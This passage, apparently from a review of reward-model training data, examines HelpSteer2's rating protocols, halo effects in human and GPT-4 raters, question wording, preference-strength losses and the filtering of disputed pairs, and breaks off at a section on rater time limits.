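*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) changed most of this. At least three raters scored every response, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness. Each prompt had only two responses, to reduce raters' mental load. They scored the two one after the other, so that a much better response would get a much better score.

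Agreement was low at first, with a kappa of 0.47 for helpfulness and 0.17 for coherence. The team then clarified unclear cases, such as whether coherence covers earlier turns in a conversation, removed unreliable raters and kept only the three closest sets of scores for each response. Agreement rose to 0.71 for helpfulness and 0.39 for coherence. Dropping prompts on which raters still differed widely raised these to 0.79 and 0.43. Some of that gain is automatic, because removing scores that disagree increases agreement whether or not the remaining scores are better. The dataset excludes about half of all annotations.

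The relationship between the attributes and helpfulness also changed. The table shows each attribute's correlation with helpfulness in the two datasets. The last two columns, calculated from the published correlations and standard deviations, show how much helpfulness rises on average with each additional point on the attribute.

| | Correlation, HelpSteer | Correlation, HelpSteer2 | Rise per point, HelpSteer | Rise per point, HelpSteer2 |
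|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

Wang and colleagues interpret the lower correlations for complexity and verbosity as a sign that these qualities influenced raters less. The last two columns don't support this for complexity, since a point of complexity went with slightly more helpfulness than before. A point of coherence also went with more helpfulness, even though its correlation fell. That correlation fell because nearly every response in HelpSteer2 was coherent (the average score was 3.64 out of 4), so coherence varied too little to track differences in helpfulness. Only verbosity declined on both measures.

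Even the change in verbosity can't be credited to the new protocol, because the prompts and responses changed too. HelpSteer's prompts averaged about 2,500 characters, and many included a document to summarize or search. HelpSteer2's prompts averaged about 700 and came mostly from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. HelpSteer2's responses came from several models, most of them stronger, and were three times as long. More detail probably helps when responses are terse and stops helping when they are already long. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports that pattern in other data, where quality ratings rose with length until responses became repetitive.

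The higher correlation for correctness also has competing explanations. Wang and colleagues suggest that once every response is coherent, accuracy decides which is more helpful. But averaging three raters' scores also reduces random errors in both ratings, which raises the correlation between them even if raters' priorities haven't changed. To isolate the protocol's effect, researchers would need scores for the same responses under both versions.

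Asking for separate attribute scores may also add little information. In the original HelpSteer, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together accounted for 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness. Correctness alone accounted for 72.7% (the square of its 0.8525 correlation with helpfulness), so the other three scores added almost nothing to a prediction of helpfulness. Correctness may be nearly all that makes a response helpful, or raters may have formed one impression and recorded it under both headings.

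### Does a verbosity score keep length out of the reward?

The main argument for attribute scores is that they make a reward model less likely to score bad responses highly. Longer responses are often better, so a reward model trained only on comparisons may learn to reward length itself. Wang and colleagues argue that a reward model also trained to predict verbosity can distinguish length from quality.

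The way these models learn gives only limited support for this. Training simply adds up the squared errors of the attribute outputs:

loss = Σ (s_k − a_k)²,

where a_k is the raters' score for attribute k and s_k is the model's prediction. The helpfulness output appears in only one term of this sum, so its best prediction is still the raters' average helpfulness score for responses of that kind. If raters overrate long responses by half a point, the best prediction includes the half point, whether or not the model has another output for verbosity. The outputs do share the same underlying network, so learning about verbosity could help the model represent length and quality separately when training data is scarce. But this would correct the model's mistakes about what raters reward, not the raters' own bias.

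A predicted verbosity score is more useful if the developer subtracts a multiple of it from the helpfulness score. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one response is predicted to score 3.4 for helpfulness and 4 for verbosity, while another scores 3.2 and 2. Subtracting 0.2 per point of verbosity leaves 2.6 and 2.8, so the less verbose response ranks higher. But someone has to choose the 0.2, and the penalty applies equally to useful detail and padding, because both raise the verbosity score.

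The original HelpSteer data provides some indirect evidence. Wang and colleagues trained a model to write responses with requested attribute scores. When they requested more verbosity, average response length rose from 422 to 1,125 characters, so the score does control length. When they left verbosity out of training, the model's grade on MT-Bench fell from 7.54 to 7.07 out of 10. But this also made the responses shorter, because they had been requesting maximum verbosity, and the grader, GPT-4, tends to favour long answers. Leaving out verbosity also lowered the model's results on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, more than leaving out correctness did. There is no obvious reason for this, so some of these differences are probably noise.

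Wang and colleagues later trained two reward models from the same Llama model, one on HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores alone and the other on all five attributes. They tested both on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model should score the better of two responses higher. The helpfulness-only model scored 93.0 and the five-attribute model 92.4.

The extra attributes therefore brought no overall gain, but the difference is small. The two models also used different learning rates, and a five-attribute model needs weights to combine its outputs into one reward, which can affect its score. The five-attribute model led in the Chat-Hard category, by 85.5 to 84.2. This category includes adversarial pairs designed to mislead a judge, so a reward model that confuses polish with quality should do worst there. A lead of 1.3 points in one of four categories is weak evidence, but it is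 the only part of the result that favours the original argument. RewardBench was not built to isolate length, so a better test would pad good responses without adding information and see which reward model's scores rise more.

### Whether raters can keep attributes apart

The halo effect occurs when a rater's overall impression of a response influences their scores for separate attributes. A high correlation between the scores for two attributes does not prove a halo effect, because bad responses are often bad in several ways. To detect it, researchers need responses that are worse in only one respect.

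Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers to mark whether responses contained each of ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, irrelevance, repetition and refusal. As an attention check, they included some responses written for a different prompt. These were irrelevant, but their facts should have been no worse than usual. The instructions defined factual errors as errors "regardless of what the request said" and explained that a correct but irrelevant response should pass on factuality. Raters still marked factual errors and self-contradiction more often in the misplaced responses, but not repetition, refusal or formatting errors.

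Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters decided early that a response was bad and then expected to find errors in it. The halo effect was strongest for attributes that take work to check. Raters agreed closely about refusals, which are easy to see (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and less closely about factual errors (0.64).

The researchers then tested whether style affects the errors that raters report. They used hidden instructions to make AI models write cautiously or assertively, and in simple or complex language. Crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google and mark the errors. The researchers also carefully checked 300 responses themselves. The table shows the share of responses, excluding refusals, in which each group found factual errors.

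| Style of response | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in assertive responses, but the researchers found about twice as many errors in those as in cautious ones. The cautious responses were probably more accurate because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Complex language made little difference to how many factual errors crowdworkers reported, though the researchers found fewer in complex responses than in simple ones.

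The researchers rated roughly 60 responses per style, so the 4-point gap between assertive and ordinary responses amounts to two or three responses. They were also judging their own experiment and acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. But the gap between what they found and what the crowdworkers reported is too large to be due to sampling error.

A reward model with a correctness output, if trained on the crowdworkers' answers, would score assertive responses as the most accurate and cautious ones as the least. A developer who then increased the weight on correctness to make a model more truthful might make it more assertive instead. With an overall rating, the developer at least knows that the score mixes several attributes.

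Overall ratings had the same weakness. A different group rated response quality from 1 to 5, and their ratings correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53. In an earlier round, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors and misrepresenting the request lowered it much less. Hosking and colleagues conclude that overall ratings give accuracy too little weight. That may be right, but they measured accuracy using errors crowdworkers reported. If crowdworkers missed most of the errors, the analysis would underestimate how much accuracy mattered to the people giving overall ratings.

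Asking about attributes may also change the overall rating. The crowdworkers who looked for errors first gave overall ratings that followed the reported errors more closely than the ratings of people who had not looked for any. Hosking and colleagues attribute this to priming, meaning that the list of errors influenced what raters then considered important. But the same people marked the errors and gave the first group's ratings, so those ratings would have matched the errors more closely even without priming. Someone who wrongly thinks a response has a factual error will mark the error and lower the rating. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to compare both groups' ratings with errors found by a third group.

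### Asking about accuracy alone

Raters who give a single verdict may overlook an error in a long, polished answer, and asking them only about accuracy might expose it. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested this using answers with known errors. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, then checked and edited the answers by hand. Some versions were correct, some had minor or major factual errors, and others had spelling or grammar mistakes. Each type came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. Raters compared pairs of answers, first for overall quality and then for accuracy, helpfulness and language separately.

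Wu and Aji report the results as Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess. As with Bradley-Terry scores, the difference between two Elo ratings gives a probability of winning. The table converts the ratings into the chance that a rater prefers a long answer with about three minor factual errors to a short answer with none. This comparison is a useful test because one answer is longer and the other is more accurate.

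| Rater | Asked about overall quality | Asked about accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 59% | 60% |
| Experts | 49% | 51% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 28% |

When asked only which answer was more accurate, GPT-4 changed its choice, but crowdworkers still favoured the long answer. GPT-4 seems to have detected the errors all along but given them little weight until it was asked about accuracy. Wu and Aji confirm that GPT-4 sometimes preferred an answer even when its written explanation identified errors in it. Crowdworkers mostly missed the errors, so asking about accuracy could not lead them to give those errors more weight.

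The comparison between people and GPT-4 is not entirely fair. People answered all three questions on one page, while GPT-4 got each in a separate request, so its answer about helpfulness could not affect its answer about accuracy. Separate pages might have helped people too. The experts, who all had at least a master's degree, judged only 200 pairs in the overall comparison, so their figures are rough. They did much better on major errors, ranking long answers that contained several of them far below short correct ones when asked about overall quality. Crowdworkers ranked those long answers slightly above the short ones.

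Asking separate questions didn't eliminate the halo effect in GPT-4's ratings either. When asked only about language, GPT-4 still rated long answers with about three minor factual errors well below correct ones, even though the errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. The difference in ratings implies that it would prefer the correct answer's language 78% of the time. Designers therefore can't assume that an AI rater's score for writing quality reflects only the writing.

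### Broad attributes and narrow checks

Asking raters a yes-or-no question about whether a response breaks a particular rule leaves less room for interpretation than asking how coherent it is. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a study of undesirable behaviour by AI models, pairs of people judged whether responses committed a specified violation. They gave the same answer 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). An AI rater agreed with people almost as often (86.7%). Each pair of people judged only 30 responses, and they knew which violation to look for.

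Broader criteria seem to have the opposite effect. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) examines how people and AI models score students' answers in economics and medicine. Human raters disagreed on most of the economics criteria but agreed more on the answer as a whole, possibly because they had different expectations for each one. HelpSteer2 shows a similar pattern for AI responses. Before the final filtering, agreement was 0.71 for helpfulness and 0.72 for correctness, but only 0.54 for verbosity, 0.42 for complexity and 0.39 for coherence. Agreement on coherence was low partly because the responses varied little, and the team selected raters and prompts by how well people agreed on helpfulness. Still, splitting a judgment into parts does not necessarily make it more reliable.

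People interpret the same question differently, which Ghafouri and colleagues count among the main reasons to doubt RLHF data. When they removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority judgment of whether a response was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. This shows how much a label can depend on which raters are included, though it doesn't show how each rater understood "harmful".

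An AI rater's overall score may reflect different considerations from a person's, even when both answer the same question. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) compares overall scores with scores for separate criteria, on tasks including essay grading. AI raters' overall scores matched people's criterion scores at least as well as people's overall scores matched AI raters' criterion scores. The gap was wide in one of three comparisons (a rank correlation of at least 0.54 against at most 0.40) and negligible in the other two. One possible reason for the gap is that the AI raters had a continuous scale, which produces fewer ties.

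High agreement between raters doesn't show that their ratings are accurate. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed fairly well about factual errors but missed most of them. A narrow question helps most when raters can answer it from the text alone, for example whether a response has the requested number of bullet points. Whether a response contains a false statement is also a yes-or-no question, but raters may need to do research or split the response into individual claims to answer it.

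### Changing only the question

Developers can also change what raters consider by rewording a single question. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in a simple computer game, where they could calculate how well each choice followed a given rule.

The player drives a vehicle around a grid. Each move costs 1 point, each coin adds 1 and reaching the destination adds 50. Participants learned the scoring, then watched pairs of short clips of the vehicle moving and chose between them. All of them knew what counted as good, but there are two reasonable ways to apply it to a clip. One is to count the points earned during the clip, which the researchers call partial return. The other is to ask how far the moves fell short of the best possible play, which they call regret:

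regret = best possible total from the start − (points in the clip + best possible total from the end).

Partial return and regret can rank two clips differently. Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from its destination, so the best possible total is 50 − 6 = 44. In clip A, it makes three moves, picks up two coins and ends up seven moves away. It has earned −1 and can still earn 43, for a total of 42, so its regret is 2. In clip B, it drives three moves straight towards the destination. It has earned −3 and can still earn 47, for a total of 44, so its regret is 0. Clip A therefore has the higher partial return, even though clip B has the lower regret.

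To train a reward model, researchers have to assume some rule connecting people's values to their choices. If they assume that people count points in the clip when people are actually judging the quality of the driving, the model will misrepresent what people value. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of getting people to follow a chosen rule and compared each with a control group.

In one experiment, 39 people saw each clip's partial return and 43 others saw its regret, with no instruction to use it. A control group of 42 saw neither. Choices followed partial return 75.3% of the time when people saw it, compared with 48.6% in the control group. For regret, the figures were 75.8% and 55.9%. These are large effects, but the interface requires the true score of each clip, which nobody has when collecting real preferences.

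**Training raters.** The researchers taught one group of ten to calculate partial return and another group of ten to calculate regret, and to choose by that quantity, with practice and feedback. Both groups followed their rule significantly more often than the control group. But the trained groups also got a different question at the end, such as which path had the "highest score so far", so the training alone may not explain the result. They were arguably reporting a calculation rather than a preference. When asked how often they agreed with their rule, those trained on partial return averaged 4.2 out of 7, while those trained on regret averaged 6.3.

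In a follow-up, people learned a rule in the delivery game and then judged clips from a different game set in space. Training on partial return still worked, but training on regret had no measurable effect on their choices. The regret group found it harder to concentrate and to calculate the quantity, which suggests the lesson was too demanding. They were also likely to follow regret without training, so there was less room for improvement.

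**Changing the wording.** Three groups of nine people had the same training and saw the same clips, but answered different questions:

- The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?"
- A second group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which was meant to encourage partial return.
- A third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which was meant to encourage regret.

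The question about immediate outcomes produced a small but statistically significant shift towards partial return (p < 0.05). The question about decision-making had no significant effect (p = 0.685). The significant result is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests, because the test treats more than 400 choices as independent when they came from nine people per group. One or two people with unusual habits could produce a small shift.

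The researchers then added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, so that a good decision could end badly. With ten people per group, neither reworded question significantly increased use of the rule it was designed for. The researchers meant "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the vehicle ended up, including by luck. Instead, it significantly increased the use of regret, a rule under which people judge the decision and ignore luck. In the first wording experiment, the researchers had chosen the wording by proposing several options and voting on them, so intuition seems to be a poor guide to how wording will affect people's answers.

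The effects on learned rewards were less consistent, so getting people to answer as the reward model assumes does not guarantee a better reward model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained reward functions on people's choices and checked how often those functions led to near-optimal driving. Both reworded questions improved the results in the game without tunnels, including the one that had not significantly changed people's choices. Training people on partial return made their choices follow the rule much more closely, but the reward function learned from those choices did worse than the control group's. The researchers attribute this to a technical problem with recovering rewards from that kind of data.

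These findings may carry over only in part to judging text. The researchers point out that most RLHF for language models treats a response as a single step, which largely removes the difference between partial return and regret. That difference could reappear when raters judge long conversations or AI agents at work, where a reasonable decision can lead to a bad result. The game also showed participants everything they needed, while a rater may not realize that a confident statement is false.

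The more general lesson is that people with the same information and the same goal can choose differently because of a few words in the question, though in the game the effect was small and sometimes went in an unintended direction. "Which response would you rather receive?" and "Which response is more accurate?" differ more than the game's questions did, but Wu and Aji's results suggest that switching between them matters only for errors the rater has already noticed.

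## Collecting scores and comparisons from the same raters

A developer can collect both scores and comparisons from the same people with little extra work, because a rater who has scored two responses has already read them. But the rater's first judgment may influence the second. HelpSteer2-Preference is the best documented case of this approach. Wang and colleagues published its guidelines, an analysis of the raters' justifications, and reward models trained on the data.

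### Three answers from each rater

Three to five raters judged each pair. After scoring the attributes, each rater called one response slightly better, better or much better than the other. Raters then wrote justifications, which averaged about four sentences.

For the comparison, the guidelines ranked four qualities and told raters to favour the higher one when two conflicted:

1. Instruction following, which includes any format the prompt explicitly asks for.
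2. Correctness. Raters should search the internet when unsure, and prefer a response that challenges a false premise.
3. Formatting, when the prompt asks for none in particular.
4. Clarity, with a penalty for needless length and irrelevant information.

If two responses were tied on everything else, raters were supposed to pick the shorter one.

The guidelines also defined the strengths of preference. Raters were to choose "slightly better" only when the two responses did not differ in instruction following or correctness. "Much better" applied when one answer was correct and the other wrong, or when only one followed all the instructions. In one example, the prompt asked for a list with lower-case letters as markers. The losing response used capitals and also claimed that faster respiration adds oxygen to the air.

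If raters follow rules this explicit, their labels will reflect the developer's priorities. But the published examples partly undercut the preference for short answers. In the example of a slight preference, the preferred response is a longer, more heavily formatted explanation of photosynthesis, chosen partly for its additional facts, and the next example also rewards additional information. This does not contradict the tie-break rule, which applies only to ties, but a rater who learns mainly from examples could conclude that they should prefer more detailed answers.

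### Did the scores decide the choices?

The strength of raters' preference between two responses correlated at 0.90 with the difference in the responses' helpfulness scores. That is much closer agreement than Bansal and colleagues found when the scores and comparisons came from different people.

The order of the questions probably explains some of the agreement between scores and choices. A rater who has just given one response a 4 and the other a 3 has nearly stated a preference, and picking the lower-scored one would look like a mistake. The same raters also gave both the scores and the choices, so a rater's fondness for bullet points would affect both. The correlation is between averages, calculated after the team had removed outlying judgments, which makes any two measures agree better. Isolating the effect of scoring first would require half the raters to compare first, which Wang and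 colleagues did not try.

Scoring first may still improve the comparison, because raters who have just rated correctness are more likely to have it in mind when they choose. Jeong and colleagues' AI raters benefited from analysing each response first, but mainly when they could not see the other one.

Raters showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores, so their choices did not simply repeat the scores. Some of these preferences could be due to chance. "Consistent" means that the average of the three closest judgments, after rounding, was not zero. If three raters see no difference and pick at random between the two "slightly better" options, all three will agree 25% of the time. With five such raters, at least three always pick the same side, so the three closest judgments always agree. The tie-break rule could add more cases, since raters who see no difference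 and follow the rule will all choose the shorter response.

Training results give firmer evidence that the comparisons add something. Wang and colleagues used the helpfulness scores to pick a winner from each pair of answers and trained one model directly on those winners, then trained another on the real comparisons. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with those of a reference model, and corrects for the advantage of longer answers. On this test, the first model won 32.6% of the time and the second 40.4%, a gap of more than three standard errors. The second model's answers were also about 7% shorter on a different test, which fits the tie-break rule but could have other causes.

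### What the written reasons show

Wang and colleagues used an AI model to check one justification per pair against a list of possible reasons. The model labeled 90.1% of the justifications as mentioning relevance, truthfulness or another quality close to the five attributes. Only 5.9% mentioned style and 1.4% sycophancy, defined as agreeing with the user's views or copying the prompt's way of writing. The researchers conclude that their guidance kept raters focused on substance.

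The categories make the 90.1% figure look better than it is. "Style" covered qualities such as friendliness, humour and an authoritative tone, while being well written (38.0% of justifications), concise (19.7%) or well structured (13.5%) counted as close to the attributes. Length and formatting, the features that critics of RLHF data worry about most, therefore fall mainly within the 90.1%.

More basically, a justification records a reason the rater can give, which may not be what decided the choice. These raters had read a ranked list of approved reasons and just scored five attributes by name. If a confident tone made a response seem more accurate, the rater would honestly write that it was more accurate. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers made that kind of mistake when they reported the fewest factual errors in assertive responses.

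Wu cites an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position, and people explained their choice by differences that did not exist. In Wu's own experiment, when participants did not notice that the page had swapped their choice, they defended the response they had not chosen. These justifications were as long as their genuine ones and took as long to write.

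HelpSteer2-Preference may have its own position effect. Raters preferred the second response 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%. Wang and colleagues point out that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, which could explain the gap without any rater bias. But if position did sway raters, their justifications would be unlikely to reveal it. A better test would change one feature of a response, keep the rest the same and see whether raters choose differently.

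The justifications did not help in training either. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained to write a justification and then name the winner scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while one trained to name only the winner scored 90.0. The justifications were free-form and the dataset was small, so a more structured format might do better.

### Forced choice

Wang and colleagues left out a tie option to stop raters from staying neutral and make them look harder for differences. Still, about 7.6% of the justifications stated no overall preference, and a few of those called the responses equal.

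Removing the tie option also doesn't remove ties from the data. If two raters call the first response slightly better and one calls the second slightly better, the average rounds to zero. The average rounded to zero in 22% of pairs, and the team left these out of training, as developers usually do with declared ties. Forced choice makes a difference when raters who would have declared a tie happen to agree, because their preference then becomes a training label. That preference may reflect a subtle difference in quality that they would otherwise have ignored, or it may reflect length or position.

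Offering ties also has a drawback, which *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) measured in AI raters. The raters compared answers that differed in how they displayed their sources. Some pairs had the same content, so a tie was correct. In others, both answers reached the right conclusion, but the one with impressive-looking citations left out a necessary step in the evidence. Two people judged 100 of these pairs, and both preferred the complete answer in 91.

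With no special instructions, AI raters often rewarded citations. Increasingly strict instructions to ignore citations eliminated this, but the raters also began to declare ties when one answer was more complete. They were still at least 93% accurate when one answer was plainly wrong, so a test with only obvious errors would have missed the problem. A two-step procedure avoided most of the loss of accuracy. The AI rater first rewrote both answers without their citations, keeping the reasoning and any gaps in it, and then compared the rewritten versions. It chose the more complete answer at least 96.5% of the time.

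A tie can therefore be correct for one pair and a missed difference for another. Human raters might not respond to strict instructions the way AI raters do, but a developer who allows ties can check for the same problem by including some pairs with a known, moderate difference in quality.

### Strength as a training signal

Wang and colleagues tested two ways of adding the strength of the preference (m = 1, 2 or 3) to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss:

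scaled loss = −m × log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

margin loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen response 0.5 above the rejected one. The ordinary loss is 0.47. If raters called the chosen response much better (m = 3), the scaled loss is 1.42 and the margin loss is 2.58. The table shows how the three losses change with the gap between the two scores, with m still at 3.

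| Chosen minus rejected score | Ordinary loss | Scaled loss | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 1.42 | 2.58 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 9.15 | 6.00 |

The scaled loss has the same effect as including the pair in the training data three times. It penalizes a serious mistake heavily but has little effect once the order is clearly right. The margin loss keeps widening the gap between the two scores until it is well above 3. It treats "much better" as a number of points on the reward model's scale, which the raters never saw.

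Scaling the loss makes the definitions of the strengths matter a great deal. Under the guidelines, a difference in correctness can earn a 3, while a small difference in formatting earns a 1, so the scaled loss gives the difference in correctness up to three times as much influence. In the made-up example from the first section, only 30% of raters noticed that the polished response B was wrong, and the ordinary loss was lowest with the correct response A scoring 0.37 below B. Suppose that the raters who noticed the error and chose A call it much better, while everyone else calls their choice slightly better. If training uses each judgment separately, the scaled loss is lowest with A scoring 0.36 above B, even though no rater has changed their choice, because the judgments of those who saw the error and chose A count for more.

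Strength can also mislead. If some raters say "much better" freely and others hardly ever do, the first group's tastes get extra weight.

### The matched comparison of 2024

The same people had scored and compared the same responses, so Wang and colleagues could test which kind of data produced better reward models. All the reward models below started from the same Llama model and were evaluated on RewardBench.

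| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ordinary loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Regression first, then comparisons with scaled loss | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the raters' answers, including the strength of each preference. The 0.3-point gap between regression and the scaled loss is too small to show which is better. Chance alone could move a score by about half a point on a test of this size, and the team used the same test, RewardBench, to pick the best version of each model.

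The gain from combining them is better supported because it was tested against a control. When the second stage used winners derived from the helpfulness scores instead of the real comparisons, the result was 92.9, no better than regression alone. This again suggests that the comparisons contained information the scores did not.

However, the raters made every comparison just after scoring. The experiment therefore shows how to train on scores and comparisons from the same sitting, but not how comparisons from people who had never scored the responses would have performed. The two training sets also don't match exactly, because filtering left 6,766 pairs for training on comparisons, while the scores covered about 10,000 prompts.

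The benefit of using preference strength mostly disappeared when Wang and colleagues trained directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the ordinary version won 40.4% of the time, the margin version 41.1% and the scaled version 41.0%.

The guidelines discouraged needless length, but that preference also did not clearly carry over to the trained model. When the team used its best reward model to train Llama, the most successful version wrote answers averaging 2,200 characters, up from 1,729. Wang and colleagues argue that the extra text was useful, since the model also did well on AlpacaEval's length-corrected score. GPT-4 made the judgments behind that score, and the original raters did not assess the longer answers.

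### What happens to disputed pairs

Before training, the team kept the three closest judgments for each pair and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than 2 points on the scale from −3 to 3. For example, if the judgments were −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three would be −1, 2 and 3, which span 4 points, so the team would drop the pair. About 10% of pairs failed this test, and the team then removed the 22% with an average of zero. Agreement between raters rose from a kappa of 0.49 to 0.88, but much of that rise was automatic because the filtering removed the judgments that disagreed most.

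Filtering seemed to help the reward model. Putting the widely disputed pairs back lowered its RewardBench score from 93.7 to 92.7, and using all the judgments instead of the closest three lowered it further, to 92.3. But RewardBench has a designated right answer for every task, so it can't measure what a reward model loses when its training data leaves out disagreements about taste.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked at what the disputes were about. They went back to HelpSteer2's individual helpfulness scores, including those the team had excluded, and found that raters favoured different responses in 24% of pairs, not counting mild disagreements. They then sorted a small sample by hand, allowing several causes per pair:

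| Cause of disagreement | Share of disputed pairs |
|---|---|
| Verbosity | 44% |
| Format | 32% |
| Errors in a response | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 22% |
| Unclear task | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% |

These disputes come from the scores, so they may not involve the same pairs that the filter on comparisons removed, but they still indicate which features are at risk. Many of the lost pairs probably set a long answer against a short one, or a list against plain paragraphs. Removing them could raise or lower the average weight given to length. It certainly removes evidence that people's tastes differ, and the reward model may then predict preferences with more certainty than the raters had. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on combined helpfulness scores and tested it on new pairs. It separated the responses by 1.57 points on average when raters agreed on a winner, and by 1.22 points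 when they were divided.

The filter can do more direct harm when a response contains an error. Suppose one of three raters spots a false statement and calls the correct response much better (3), while the other two miss it and find the polished response slightly better (−1 each). The judgments span 4 points, so the filter removes the pair. If five raters judge the pair and two spot the error, the three closest judgments come from the raters who missed it, so the pair stays in and the wrong response wins. Wang and colleagues accept that wide disagreement can mean raters overlooked something. A developer could send such pairs to an expert instead of deleting them.

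### What later datasets changed

By 2025, chatbots were handling longer and more specialised tasks, which general raters struggle to judge. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) therefore recruited people with science degrees, working programmers and fluent speakers of 13 languages, as well as collecting more general data. More than 6,400 raters judged 40,476 pairs of responses.

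Raters still scored five attributes first and then chose one of six preference strengths, with no option for a tie. The new guidelines added checkboxes for specific faults, such as incorrect or missing information. Raters also had to explain each response's helpfulness score in a separate paragraph that did not mention the other response, which should encourage them to judge each one on its own. The filtering stayed much the same.

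The team stopped using RewardBench because the best reward models scored above 95% and some tasks contained clues to the correct answer. In the mathematics tasks, for instance, correct and incorrect solutions marked their final answers differently. RM-Bench, one of the replacements, takes a good answer, inserts an error that may be a single word, and varies the length and formatting of both versions, so it can measure how much style misleads a reward model.

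Answer length strongly affected some of the reward models. A model trained on the English data scored the correct answer higher 84.6% of the time when both answers were concise, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong one was longer. For a model trained on the data in other languages, accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. The two datasets differed in their prompts, raters and the company managing the work, so the cause of the difference is unclear. Raters in both had scored verbosity separately, but this evidently did not prevent length from affecting the reward.

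The programming data offers weak evidence that the instructions given to raters affect what a reward model learns. Raters had to consider whether code worked, had enough comments and followed an established style. A reward model trained only on their judgments was right 94.0% of the time on RM-Bench when length and formatting favoured the correct answer. When length and formatting favoured the wrong answer, it was right 52.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for a model trained on the general data. No group of programmers rated code without these instructions, so the nature of code may explain some of the difference.

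Raters also used the strength scale differently across groups. They mostly called the winner "better" in the general, science and programming data, while the overall preference in the multilingual data was most often close to a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI, the data-labelling company that managed the first three groups, may have trained its raters to be more decisive. But it also managed HelpSteer2-Preference, where near-ties were most common. Their other explanation, easier prompts, fits better because HelpSteer2-Preference and the multilingual data drew their prompts from the same collection. Either way, the scaled loss gives more weight per pair to the groups with stronger preferences.

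Other developers have moved away from this design. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) had at least ten people judge the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, to preserve disagreement. Raters chose the best of four responses and explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. The researchers also asked a model for four responses with diverse values instead of sampling four separately, because separate samples tend to express similar values and raters can't reveal a preference for something that none of the options offers. This raised the share of sets with at least one response expressing traditional values from 15% to 60%.

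*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a search assistant built for RedNote, a Chinese social media platform. Raters first judge each answer alone against minimum requirements such as factual grounding, safety and format, then compare answers side by side for overall preference. In the training data, the requirements get yes-or-no labels and the more subjective qualities get comparisons. This division matches what the experiments on how answers are displayed suggest about which qualities are easy to judge one answer at a time.

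The team also divides its raters into two groups. Both see the query and the answer, but only the second sees an AI evaluator's reasoning and sources. That group can catch subtle fabrications but may trust the evaluator too much. When the groups disagree, senior experts examine the case and decide, rather than deleting it.

The final reward is a weighted average of the scores on subjective qualities, multiplied by a geometric mean of the scores on the minimum requirements, with a small adjustment to avoid zeros. Multiplying the two should prevent fluency from making up for false claims, but failing a requirement doesn't reduce the reward to zero. The paper lists nine requirements. If they all count equally, an answer that completely fails one and meets the other eight loses about 40% of its reward. If that answer scored 0.95 on the subjective qualities, it would get 0.57, which is still more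 than an answer that meets all nine requirements but scores 0.50 on the subjective qualities.

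## Setting the time allowed for each judgment

The guidelines for HelpSteer2-Preference told raters to search the internet when they were unsure whether a response was correct. How often raters search depends on how much time they have and whether taking longer costs them money.

Raters need very different amounts of time for different tasks, so a limit that is generous for one can be far too short for another. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), people took just under a minute on average to judge how helpful or harmless a response was. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters took about seven minutes to compare two long answers to deliberately hard questions.

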